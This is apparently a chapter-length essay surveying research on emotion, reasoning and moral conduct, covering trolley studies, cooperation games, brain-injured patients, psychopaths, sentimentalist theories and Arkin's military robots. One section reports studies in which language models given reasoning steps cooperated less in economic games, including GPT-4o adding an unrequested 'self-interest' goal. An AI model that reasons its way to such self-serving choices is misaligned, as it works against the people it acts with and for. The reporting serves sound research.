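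Greene gave the argument in full in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He argued that a gut reaction can be reliable only if trial and error has shaped it, through natural selection, a culture's history or the person's own life. All three have shaped a mother's alarm when her baby cries. But when people have too little of any of these kinds of experience with a problem, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for their gut reactions to get it right. He concluded that people should rely more on deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar problems, including those created by new technology and disputes between groups whose moral instincts developed separately.

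This is much narrower than the Remedy claim that people with less passion would do less wrong. Greene thinks moral emotions are usually a good guide in everyday life, where the main danger is that someone will put himself ahead of his group. For example, a twinge of guilt is enough to guide a man tempted to leave a restaurant without paying, so he doesn't need a cost-benefit analysis.

Before 2009, Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer had argued that brain research gives people a reason to discount their deontological intuitions and keep their utilitarian ones. Berker objected that every argument of this type has one of two faults. Some versions rest on the inference that an intuition is untrustworthy because emotion or evolution produced it. This is a bad inference, since fear is an emotion with a long evolutionary history and is often a response to real danger.

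The better versions of the neuroscientific argument against deontology rest on the claim that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the killer is close enough to touch his victim. But a brain scan cannot show that closeness is irrelevant, because that takes ethical reasoning. Anyone who reaches that conclusion can dismiss the intuition without knowing which part of the brain it came from, so the argument does not need the neuroscience.

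Greene circulated a reply in 2010, *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he described as work in progress. Königs (2018) recounts that Greene has since modified his argument several times and worked hard to show that his findings matter to it. Psychology does bear on the version about unfamiliar problems, since whether experience has had any chance to shape an intuition is a factual question.

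However, trial and error can improve a moral intuition only if people can tell which results were errors, and that is itself a moral judgment. The argument also shows at most that gut reactions are unreliable on new problems, not that deliberation is reliable. A committee deciding who gets a scarce new drug can deliberate for weeks, but it has to start from some idea of what matters, and its members get much of that idea from the same intuitions.

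### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

People who approve of pushing the stranger show only that they are willing to break one rule, although Greene's theory credits them with weighing everyone's welfare. Utilitarianism requires much more, including the equal concern for distant strangers that made it so hard for Gips's diner to justify a meal out. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports four online studies with Americans that tested whether people who approve of such sacrifices also have this equal concern.

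In their first study, 194 people judged four dilemmas of the footbridge type and also rated misconduct at work, such as an underpaid executive who pads his expenses by $3,000 a year. People who approved of more sacrifices were more lenient about the misconduct (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They also scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, such as being unconcerned about life's losers (a correlation of 0.29).

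The second study asked 283 people how much of an imaginary $100 bonus they would give to a charity working in poor countries. Those who approved of more sacrifices offered slightly less (−0.12), but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathic traits. Participants were also more likely to approve of killing one person when they themselves would be among the survivors, which should make no difference to a utilitarian. In the third study, with 190 people, approving of sacrifices was unrelated to thinking that the rich should help the poor abroad or that people should give things up for future generations.

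The fourth study, with 232 people, used stories that stated which choice would do the most good, such as giving to a foreign charity that would save more lives than one at home. Again, people who approved of pushing the stranger were no more likely to think it wrong to put oneself, one's family or one's country first.

These correlations are small: even the link with psychopathic traits accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people in the first study, and it was absent in the third. Most people who would push the stranger are not callous, but their verdicts are poor evidence of benevolence. Kahane argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that this is because an egoist rejects conventional moral rules just as a utilitarian does. Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion also approve of more such sacrifices than other people.

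In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane and his co-authors treat willingness to harm one person for the sake of others and impartial concern for everyone as two separate tendencies. They cite people who have donated a kidney to a stranger, a highly impartial act. Other researchers had found that these donors have more empathic concern than average and are better at recognising fear in a face. If those findings hold generally, the people who come closest to the utilitarian ideal in practice feel more for others than most people do, and a remedy that dulled their feelings might make them less generous.

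### From judgment to behaviour

People's verdicts on a dilemma are also a poor guide to what they do. In their fourth study, Kahane and colleagues gave participants a bonus of up to a dollar and let them donate any part of it to an effective charity. On average people gave 36 cents, and 41% gave nothing. The amount was unrelated to their verdicts on pushing the stranger or on the other stories. Several of those stories were about giving money to charity, and people who judged that others ought to give did not give more themselves. However, a dollar may be too little to reveal much about generosity.

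Bostyn and two colleagues (2018) turned the switch dilemma into a real choice. Quinlan and Cohen describe how participants in a laboratory saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenters told each participant that the five mice would get a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of those facing the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it.

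The Public Goods Game, used by experimental economists, comes closer than experiments with mice or trolleys to ordinary wrongdoing, in which someone gains at other people's expense. Four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Every dollar a player puts in returns only 50 cents to him, so he earns most by keeping his money. But if all four put in everything, each doubles his money.

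In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies using games of this sort. People who decided quickly gave more than people who took their time. To test whether speed caused the difference, the researchers made some participants decide within ten seconds and others wait at least that long, and the hurried group gave more. They concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. This would count against the passion-over-reason view, because the generosity comes from impulse and calculation reduces it.

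A large replication did not reproduce the finding. Bouwmeester and colleagues' 2017 *Registered Replication Report* combined new experiments from 21 laboratories, all following the same plan. Participants told to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait, which is practically no difference. In the original data, the same calculation showed that those told to hurry gave 8.6 points more.

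About two-thirds of the hurried participants had missed the ten-second deadline. When the replicators left out everyone who broke the time rule, as the original researchers had done, the hurried group gave about 10 points more. But leaving people out can create such a difference by itself. Suppose that selfish players are slower to decide, whatever the instructions. Dropping everyone who broke the time rule would then remove many selfish players from the hurried group but few from the other group, since almost anyone can wait ten seconds. The hurried group would look more generous even if hurrying had no effect on how much anyone gave.

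Kvarven and colleagues, in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), pooled 82 experiments that used time pressure, distraction, mental tiredness or direct instructions to make people rely on intuition. Overall, relying on intuition slightly increased cooperation, but there was no detectable effect without the six experiments that told participants to follow emotion over reason. Those participants may have guessed that the experimenter wanted them to be kind. If the effect is real, though, emotion rather than speed makes people more generous.

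Studies of honesty give the passion-over-reason view some of its best support in this literature. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting a higher number, so they can cheat without being caught. Köbis and colleagues pooled such studies in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019). Their analysis of how many participants lied covered 73 comparisons and more than 12,000 people. Pushing people towards intuition raised the odds of lying by a little under 50% when the lie harmed nobody in particular, for instance by costing only the experimenters money. It had no significant effect when the lie harmed an identifiable person, such as another participant.

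Köbis and colleagues suggest that people quickly feel both tempted by easy money and reluctant to hurt someone, and that the two feelings may cancel out. They warn that fewer studies involved an identifiable victim and that results varied widely between studies. If they are right, a traveller planning to pad an expense claim against a large company might decide against it after a night's sleep, but the delay would make less difference if a colleague had to pay.

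These experiments test whether deliberation improves conduct when temptation is mild. None of them provoked strong passion. A person given ten seconds to divide a few dollars is rushed, but not furious, jealous or desperate. The view that people do wrong when passion overcomes reason could therefore still be right about more extreme cases, such as a man who has just found his wife with someone else.

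### Language models in cooperation games

Researchers can run a related test on language models by comparing the answers a model gives immediately with those it gives after writing out a chain of reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) takes its title and main question from the 2012 study. Li and Shirado first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a Public Goods Game in which each of four players has 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them all. They ran each version of the game 100 times.

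GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60% when Li and Shirado had it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, and it was 33% with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

They then compared four ordinary models with counterparts built to reason before answering, again running 100 trials of each game. In the Dictator Game, a player with 100 points decides how many to give to a partner who has none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double. The table shows the average share given in the Dictator Game and how often each model cooperated in the other two.

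| Model | Dictator Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

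The reasoning version was less cooperative in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated more than 90% of the time with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma even without reasoning. A model's developer mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned. Of the comparisons in the table, Claude's best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it uses one model in two modes. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, and their training may have differed in other ways that affect cooperation.

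Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish a player who had behaved selfishly. When one player took points from another, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 did so in 59%. Gemini showed a similar pattern, but results for the DeepSeek and Claude models varied by game. Punishment is harder to interpret than giving, since a player who declines to punish may be lenient or may not care.

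In another experiment, groups of four models played the Public Goods Game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1, a reasoning model. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of what the others contributed. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 models earned less overall. Groups with two of each model started at 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%.

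A five-step trial that Li and Shirado describe suggests why. GPT-4o listed the consequences of cooperating and of keeping the points, compared them, and then added a step to consider uncertainty and ensure "self-interest". Its instructions did not include maximising its own points. It may have adopted the goal that textbooks give to players in such games and then reasoned correctly towards it. Li and Shirado offer a different but compatible explanation. They speculate that training on human feedback makes a model's immediate answers cooperative, while some reasoning techniques derive from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

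Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which used a repeated Public Goods Game in which models could spend points to reward or punish one another. OpenAI's o1 models struggled to sustain cooperation, while some ordinary models kept it high. This supports the original result, though it is not an exact replication. Much more capable models have since replaced those in both studies. Points in a game are also worth nothing to a model, so the results may be weak evidence of how it would treat people in a real task. Researchers have separately studied whether deliberation makes Claude models more careful before destructive actions.

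### Whether deliberation improves conduct

On this evidence, deliberation does not consistently make conduct better or worse. It seems to reduce some petty cheating and make little difference to how much people give, but it made several language models markedly less cooperative. The results fit Hume's account, in which reason works out how to reach a goal but does not set the goal. Given an extra minute, someone who wants to keep his money can work out that he loses 50 cents on every dollar he contributes, while someone who wants the group to do well can work out that they could all double their money. Predicting that a person or a machine will behave better after thinking longer therefore requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

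## People with impaired emotion and the sentimentalist account of morality

Hurrying or distracting people changes how long they think but not what they feel. Reducing someone's emotions and observing their behavior would more directly test the Remedy claim, that people with less passion would do less wrong. Ethics committees would not allow this experiment, but some people have brain injuries with a similar effect, and others seem to have had little compassion or guilt since childhood. Researchers have studied both groups, and philosophers have used the results to argue about whether morality depends on emotion.

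### Damasio's patients

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio made famous his patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the frontal lobes and near the midline. One patient, whom he called Elliot, had been a good husband and a respected employee until surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, and he could list sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation. But he could no longer hold a job, he lost his savings in a bad business venture, and his marriage ended. He described all this calmly, and Damasio came to think that Elliot chose badly because he felt so little.

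According to Damasio, most people who consider a bad option get a faint unpleasant feeling in the body, which steers them away before they have reasoned about it. Elliot had no such feeling to narrow his choices. This supports Wallach's suspicion that a reasoner without emotions might not know what to consider. However, Elliot mostly harmed his own interests, which is different from wronging other people.

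Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues (2007) later tested moral judgment directly in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, a study of six adults with damage to this area on both sides of the brain. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. None had normal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures, such as scenes of mutilation. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and found all three severely impaired in five of them.

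The researchers compared these patients with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would take the action described in each. The patients answered like the other two groups when the scenario had nothing to do with morality or when the harm was indirect, as in the switch dilemma. They differed only on the 21 scenarios about harming someone directly.

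Eight of those 21 were easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient said no, as did practically everyone else. The other 13 were hard, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. For example, if a third of healthy people said yes to smothering the baby, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 70% of the patients said yes.

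Koenigs and colleagues think the patients were relying on rules they already knew, one that forbids hurting people and another that favours saving as many as possible. Both rules count against abandoning the baby, so the patients gave the normal answer. In the hard cases the rules conflict, and most people's horror at the act influences their answer. The patients felt little horror, so they answered according to how many people would be saved.

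The study had only six patients, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, and their answers do not show that they would really smother anyone. But other researchers have found supporting evidence. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, while patients with this damage endorse it without any such response.

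### What the patients lost and kept

These patients are a poor model of a person without passion, because they still get angry. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to badly controlled frustration. They have little compassion or guilt in most circumstances, but they can be short-tempered when provoked.

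*The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that no simple account of reduced emotion can explain both results. It also notes that players of the Ultimatum Game won or lost real money, while the dilemmas had no consequences. The injury is a problem for the Remedy claim because it removed some of the feelings that restrain people but left anger, which often drives them to do harm. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the patients need less anger, and that nobody has yet tested a person who lost every emotion equally.

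The damage may affect more than emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that these patients judge acts mainly by their results and neglect what the person intended. Suppose a woman stirs what she believes is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her, while these patients would tend to excuse her because the colleague is fine. The review suggests that they have difficulty using any information beyond what they are currently experiencing, including other people's intentions. If so, this difficulty could partly explain their unusual verdicts.

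### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines a lack of empathy and guilt with dishonesty and poor impulse control. Psychologists usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, on which a trained interviewer scores each of 20 traits from 0 to 2. Psychopaths are hard to use as evidence for either the view that people do wrong because they lack feeling or the view that they do wrong because passion overcomes reason. A psychopath who beats up a stranger may do so because he has no pity or because he cannot control himself.

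Researchers have therefore concentrated on the Knowledge claim and asked whether psychopaths know that what they do is wrong. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. Children as young as three can do this. They say talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but pulling someone's hair would still be wrong.

Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues summarise Blair's results in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*. Offenders who were not psychopaths rated moral offences, such as a child hitting another child, as more serious than conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt, and as less dependent on what an authority permits. The psychopaths made no such distinction. Blair argued that children normally learn not to hit because they find the victim's distress unpleasant. In his account, a child who does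 not mind that distress learns only that hitting, like talking in class, is against the rules.

But Blair's theory predicts that psychopaths will think hitting is acceptable if a teacher permits it, and the psychopaths he studied said it would still be wrong. They rated hitting much as other offenders did, and said wearing a skirt was just as wrong when the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that his subjects, who were in custody, wanted to look reformed. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) notes that the same answers could equally mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

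In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed the incentive to condemn everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of offences, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick those out. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

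Levy thinks the revised test measured a different ability. Blair had asked people what they themselves thought was wrong, while the new instructions in effect asked them to predict what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can learn which acts a village considers wrong without agreeing about any of them, and a clever psychopath might do the same with his own society. Levy points out that intelligence strongly predicted success on the test. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did somewhat worse, as Blair's theory would predict.

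A later survey experiment tried to separate the two abilities by asking some people whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that the unusual answers of people high in psychopathy seem to come partly from a weaker grasp of society's standards and partly from different personal standards.

### Psychopaths and sacrificial dilemmas

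If weak social emotions explain the frontal patients' answers, psychopaths should give similar ones. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 of the same dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. A stressful test confirmed that the psychopaths' emotions were unusual, since cortisol, a stress hormone, rose significantly in the other two groups but not in them.

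All three groups were more willing to cause harm indirectly than directly, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths also did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and colleagues concluded that normal social emotions are not necessary for such judgments, and that psychopaths understand morality but lack the motivation to act on it.

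Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the psychopaths' average willingness to cause harm was higher on eight of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others. The second half of the paper's title also goes beyond its data, because neither the dilemmas nor the questionnaire measured whether anyone cared. Cima and colleagues inferred indifference from the men's crimes and diagnosis.

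Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had mixed two types of psychopath. They divided 24 psychopathic prisoners in Wisconsin into low-anxiety and high-anxiety groups. In theory, low-anxiety psychopaths have an inborn emotional deficit, while in high-anxiety psychopaths the disorder arises indirectly, often from too much emotion. The table shows how many of the proposed acts each group said they would commit.

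| Group | Direct physical harm | Indirect harm or rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths with low anxiety (12) | 58% | 73% |
| Psychopaths with high anxiety (12) | 49% | 79% |
| Other prisoners (24) | 46% | 59% |

Only the psychopaths with low anxiety were significantly more willing than other prisoners to cause direct harm, like the frontal patients. But the two types of psychopath did not differ significantly from each other in the main analysis, so the evidence for the distinction is weak. Both types were more willing to take the actions in the last column, which included lying on a tax return. Lying on a tax return does not save anyone's life, so it is hard to describe this willingness as concern for the greater good.

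The largest summary of this research, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2016), pooled 23 studies with 4,376 people and found small differences. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, which corresponds to about 3% and 1% of the differences between people. Marshall and colleagues also analyzed what people consider morally relevant and found preliminary signs of a different pattern of concerns. In some of the studies they reviewed, people high in psychopathy cared less about harm and fairness but about as much as others did about loyalty or authority.

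The wording of the questions may hide part of the deficit. Cima's team and Koenigs's team both asked "Would you…?", a question about choice. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites work linking psychopathy to choosing to sacrifice someone but not to thinking the sacrifice right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* adds that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and were not designed to isolate what people think about causing distress.

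Most psychopaths can probably say which acts other people consider wrong, and many may agree that those acts are wrong. The Knowledge claim can therefore be true of someone whose wrongdoing has little to do with passion. For example, a swindler who calmly empties a widow's account knows that other people consider this wrong. Reminding him of the rule or giving him longer to think would not stop him.

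### Three kinds of sentimentalism

Psychologists and philosophers have often cited these patients as evidence for sentimentalism. But the term covers several claims, which imply different things about a person or machine without feelings.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that a moral judgment usually appears in the mind suddenly, as an intuition, and that people reason afterwards to justify it, much as a lawyer argues for a client. He allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment alone, but thought this was rare. He thought they more often change their minds when someone else's argument triggers a new intuition. Haidt contrasts reasoning with intuition, which includes a flash of liking or disliking but need not amount to a full emotion such as anger or guilt.

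In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that ordinary moral judgment requires both a learned body of rules against harming others and a natural aversion to others' suffering. He thinks the aversion makes those rules feel more serious than rules about dress, and makes breaking them seem wrong even when someone permits it. To test whether strong feeling has the same effect on a rule of etiquette, he asked people about a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, and those who were less easily disgusted were more likely to say the host's permission made it acceptable.

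The philosopher Jesse Prinz went furthest, arguing in *The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments* (2006) that to believe something is wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. By this he meant a disposition to feel emotions such as anger at others who do it and guilt at doing it oneself. People can have the disposition without feeling the emotions at that moment, so someone can calmly and sincerely say that theft is wrong. On this view, a person without the disposition who said the same thing would only be repeating what other people say.

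The frontal patients are a problem for Prinz, because five of the six had severely impaired guilt, yet all of them refused to abandon the baby. He could reply that they can still feel anger at a parent who abandons a baby, or that they were repeating a rule they once believed in the full sense. Nichols can explain them more easily, since on his theory a person can keep the rules after losing much of the feeling. Blair found that psychopaths treated conventional rules as moral. The opposite result would have supported Nichols, but to explain this one he needs Blair's further assumption that the psychopaths were trying to impress the authorities.

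### Disgust and moral dumbfounding

Two other kinds of evidence once made the sentimentalist case look stronger than it does now. In the 2000s, several experimenters reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when something unrelated disgusted them, such as a foul smell in the room. This seemed to show that emotion causes moral judgments, because the smell was no reason to condemn anyone.

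In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies of this question, including unpublished ones. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it was −0.01, or practically zero.

That result removes an argument for sentimentalism but doesn't refute any of its three forms. Prinz's theory concerns disapproval of the act itself, and a person can be furious about a theft whether or not the room smells bad. Nichols's theory also doesn't require disgust from an unrelated source to affect moral judgments. The result counts more against the view, popular at the time, that any passing feeling can sway moral judgment.

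Haidt's best-known evidence was moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a judgment after running out of reasons for it. He and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, on holiday. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students said at once that this was wrong and mentioned the risk of a deformed child, then remembered the contraception. They tried other reasons, which the story had also excluded, and some said that they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong.

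Edward Royzman and two colleagues challenged this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They found that many people do not believe the story's claim that nobody was harmed. A student who expects the siblings to regret it later has a reason for her judgment, even if the interviewer dismisses that reason. When the researchers set aside people who had such reasons, very few seemed truly dumbfounded. Others have since reported dumbfounding in new experiments, so it may be real but less common than Haidt suggested. Failing to state a reason is also weak evidence of having none. Most people cannot state the grammatical rule that makes a sentence sound wrong to them, but this does not show that their judgment comes from emotion.

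### Rationalist replies

Joshua May builds on that point in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that moral judgment depends mainly on reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, about things like what an act will cause and whether the person meant it. Emotions often result from this reasoning. A commuter who feels a sharp blow on the back gets angry if he thinks someone hit him on purpose, then calms down when he sees that she tripped. May also argues that psychopaths have trouble with attention and with learning from punishment, so their misconduct need not come from weak feelings alone. The frontal patients' neglect of intentions fits his account well, since people who overlook intentions lack information they need to make good moral judgments.

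Still, evidence that moral judgment depends mostly on reasoning does not show that reasoning alone would be enough. Cima and colleagues mention a compromise in which some other process determines whether a person judges an act wrong, and emotion only adjusts how wrong it seems. On that view, a person with little feeling would recognise the same wrongs as everyone else but mind them less, which could matter a great deal when he has something to gain.

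Jeanette Kennett addressed motivation in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. Kennett argued that if empathy were the source of moral concern, these people should resemble psychopaths, but they do not. Many are unusually conscientious and use explicit reasoning to work out what other people need and what fairness requires. She took this as support for Kant's view that moral motivation comes from a concern to act for good reasons. Blair found that autistic children could tell moral rules from conventional ones.

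Critics reply that a person can have difficulty recognising another's distress without being indifferent to it. An autistic man may miss the signs that a friend is upset, and then be very upset himself when she tells him. He also has other feelings, perhaps including a strong dislike of unfairness. The people in Kennett's cases all have emotions, so the cases show only that a person can be moral without easily reading other people's emotions.

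Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) argues that people should rely on reason and compassion rather than empathy. Bloom uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one believes another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it draws attention to one attractive or nearby victim and away from thousands of others. In an experiment he describes, people who had imagined the feelings of a sick girl on a waiting list tended to move her ahead of children who needed treatment more. Compassion, in his sense, is concern for others that does not involve sharing their pain. It is still a feeling, and the frontal patients had largely lost it, so the book does not defend the unemotional reasoner, though it is easily read that way. Prinz has also argued against empathy while remaining a sentimentalist.

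### Losing emotions and never having had them

The adult patients had normal feelings for decades before their injuries, and learned in the usual way that hitting is wrong. Their moral knowledge may depend on emotions they no longer have, as the knowledge of harmony of a composer who has gone deaf depends on years of hearing. These patients therefore cannot show what a mind that had never felt anything would know about morality.

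In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose frontal lobes were damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes, yet they lied, stole and attacked people, and showed no remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children. *The neurobiology of moral sense* also reports that early damage to this area can interfere with moral development and lead to severe antisocial behaviour. This suggests that the social emotions matter more for acquiring a conscience than for keeping what one has already learned. But two cases cannot establish this, especially since the injury may also have impaired learning in other ways.

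The table compares these groups with a hypothetical agent that has never had emotions.

| | Compassion and guilt | Anger and appetite | How they learned moral rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients injured as adults | Mostly lost | Present, with anger poorly controlled | With normal emotions |
| Patients injured in infancy | Impaired almost from the start | Present | With impaired emotions |
| Psychopaths | Weak, probably since childhood | Present | With little reaction to others' distress |
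| Agent that never had emotions | None | None | Without emotions, if at all |

Everyone in the table still wants things. The young adults who stole wanted money or excitement, and a psychopath who attacks someone may be angry or showing off. An agent without emotions or appetites would have none of these motives, so these people's crimes are no evidence that it would commit similar ones. If Hume was right, any harm it did would depend on the goal someone gave it, and studies of brain injuries provide no evidence about that.

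The patients count against the reassuring idea that a person would judge moral questions better without feelings. Elliot's intelligence was intact, but it did not make up for the emotion he had lost.

Blair's account of learning suggests that compassion and guilt could be hard to replace. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a child learns to avoid hurting people because the victim's distress acts as a punishment. An agent indifferent to distress would need another kind of training. Levy mentions other possible ways to gain moral knowledge, such as learning a system of rules or an ideal of good character, and the patient studies don't rule these out. Training a machine on human writing is one attempt of this kind.

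Haidt, Nichols and Prinz would each judge the result differently. Haidt's theory describes how human judgments arise and implies little about whether another kind of mind could judge well. On Nichols's theory, the machine could know every rule against harm but would need some substitute for feeling to treat those rules as more binding than a dress code. Prinz would say it had no moral beliefs, however accurately it predicted what people condemn. It might still behave well, because reliably refusing to help a swindler protects the widow's savings whether or not the machine disapproves of him.

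## Ronald Arkin's robot soldier without fear or anger

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried with US Army funding to design a military robot that would reliably refuse to do wrong. He thought that robots that choose and attack targets on their own could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and on enemy soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Unlike Gips and Dietrich, Arkin explicitly gave a robot's lack of emotion as a reason to expect better conduct from it. But this was only one of his six reasons, and his design also included a substitute for guilt.

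### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin set out his reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), an article drawn mainly from his 2009 book. He expected robots to behave better than people, though not perfectly. The table lists the reasons in his order and shows how much each depends on robots lacking emotion.

| Arkin's reason | What it depends on | Part played by missing emotion |
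|---|---|---|
| A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, because it need not protect itself | Expendability | Some: it has no fear of death, but its owners must also be willing to lose it |
| It will have better sensors than people have, such as radar that sees through walls | Sensors | None |
| Designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgment or cause anger and frustration | Missing emotion | All |
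| It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress do | Freedom from a thinking error | Some: stress makes the error worse |
| It can combine information from many sources before a person could | Speed | None |
| It can watch everyone on a mixed team and report violations | Monitoring | Perhaps some: loyalty to friends can keep soldiers quiet |

Only one of Arkin's six reasons rests entirely on robots' lack of emotion. He supports it with the philosopher Michael Walzer's remark that fear and hysteria are always latent in combat and push soldiers towards crime. Arkin adds that robots "need not suffer similarly".

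A robot's expendability may matter more than its lack of fear or anger. Suppose a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint at night. It could contain a bomb or a family who have not seen the sign, and a soldier has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. A robot could let the car come close enough to find out, and if there was a bomb, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier. The robot wouldn't need to make its own decisions to have this advantage, because an operator steering it from a safe distance could wait just as long.

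Arkin illustrates the thinking error with the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He cites the view that its crew fitted new information into what they already believed was happening. Stress makes people prone to this error, but a program could make it without stress if its designers gave too much weight to its first identification of a target.

Arkin emphasized emotion more in a shorter article, *Ethical Robots in Warfare*. He argued that engineers can build robots that do not exhibit "fear, anger, frustration, or revenge", and that they can design robots for battle, whereas people did not evolve to function in it. His list of reasons people ignore the laws of war in combat included vengeance, anger and frustration, but also the desire for victory at any cost, which a general can have while sitting calmly at a desk.

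Other writers soon repeated the part of Arkin's argument about emotion. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, wrote that robots without "emotions and other liabilities" could fight more ethically than soldiers prone to anger and vengeance. They named fatigue and low morale in the same sentence, so even for them passion was only part of the problem.

### The Army's survey of troops in Iraq

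Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by an Army mental health team. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's summary, reports that about 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking someone, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done this as those with low levels.

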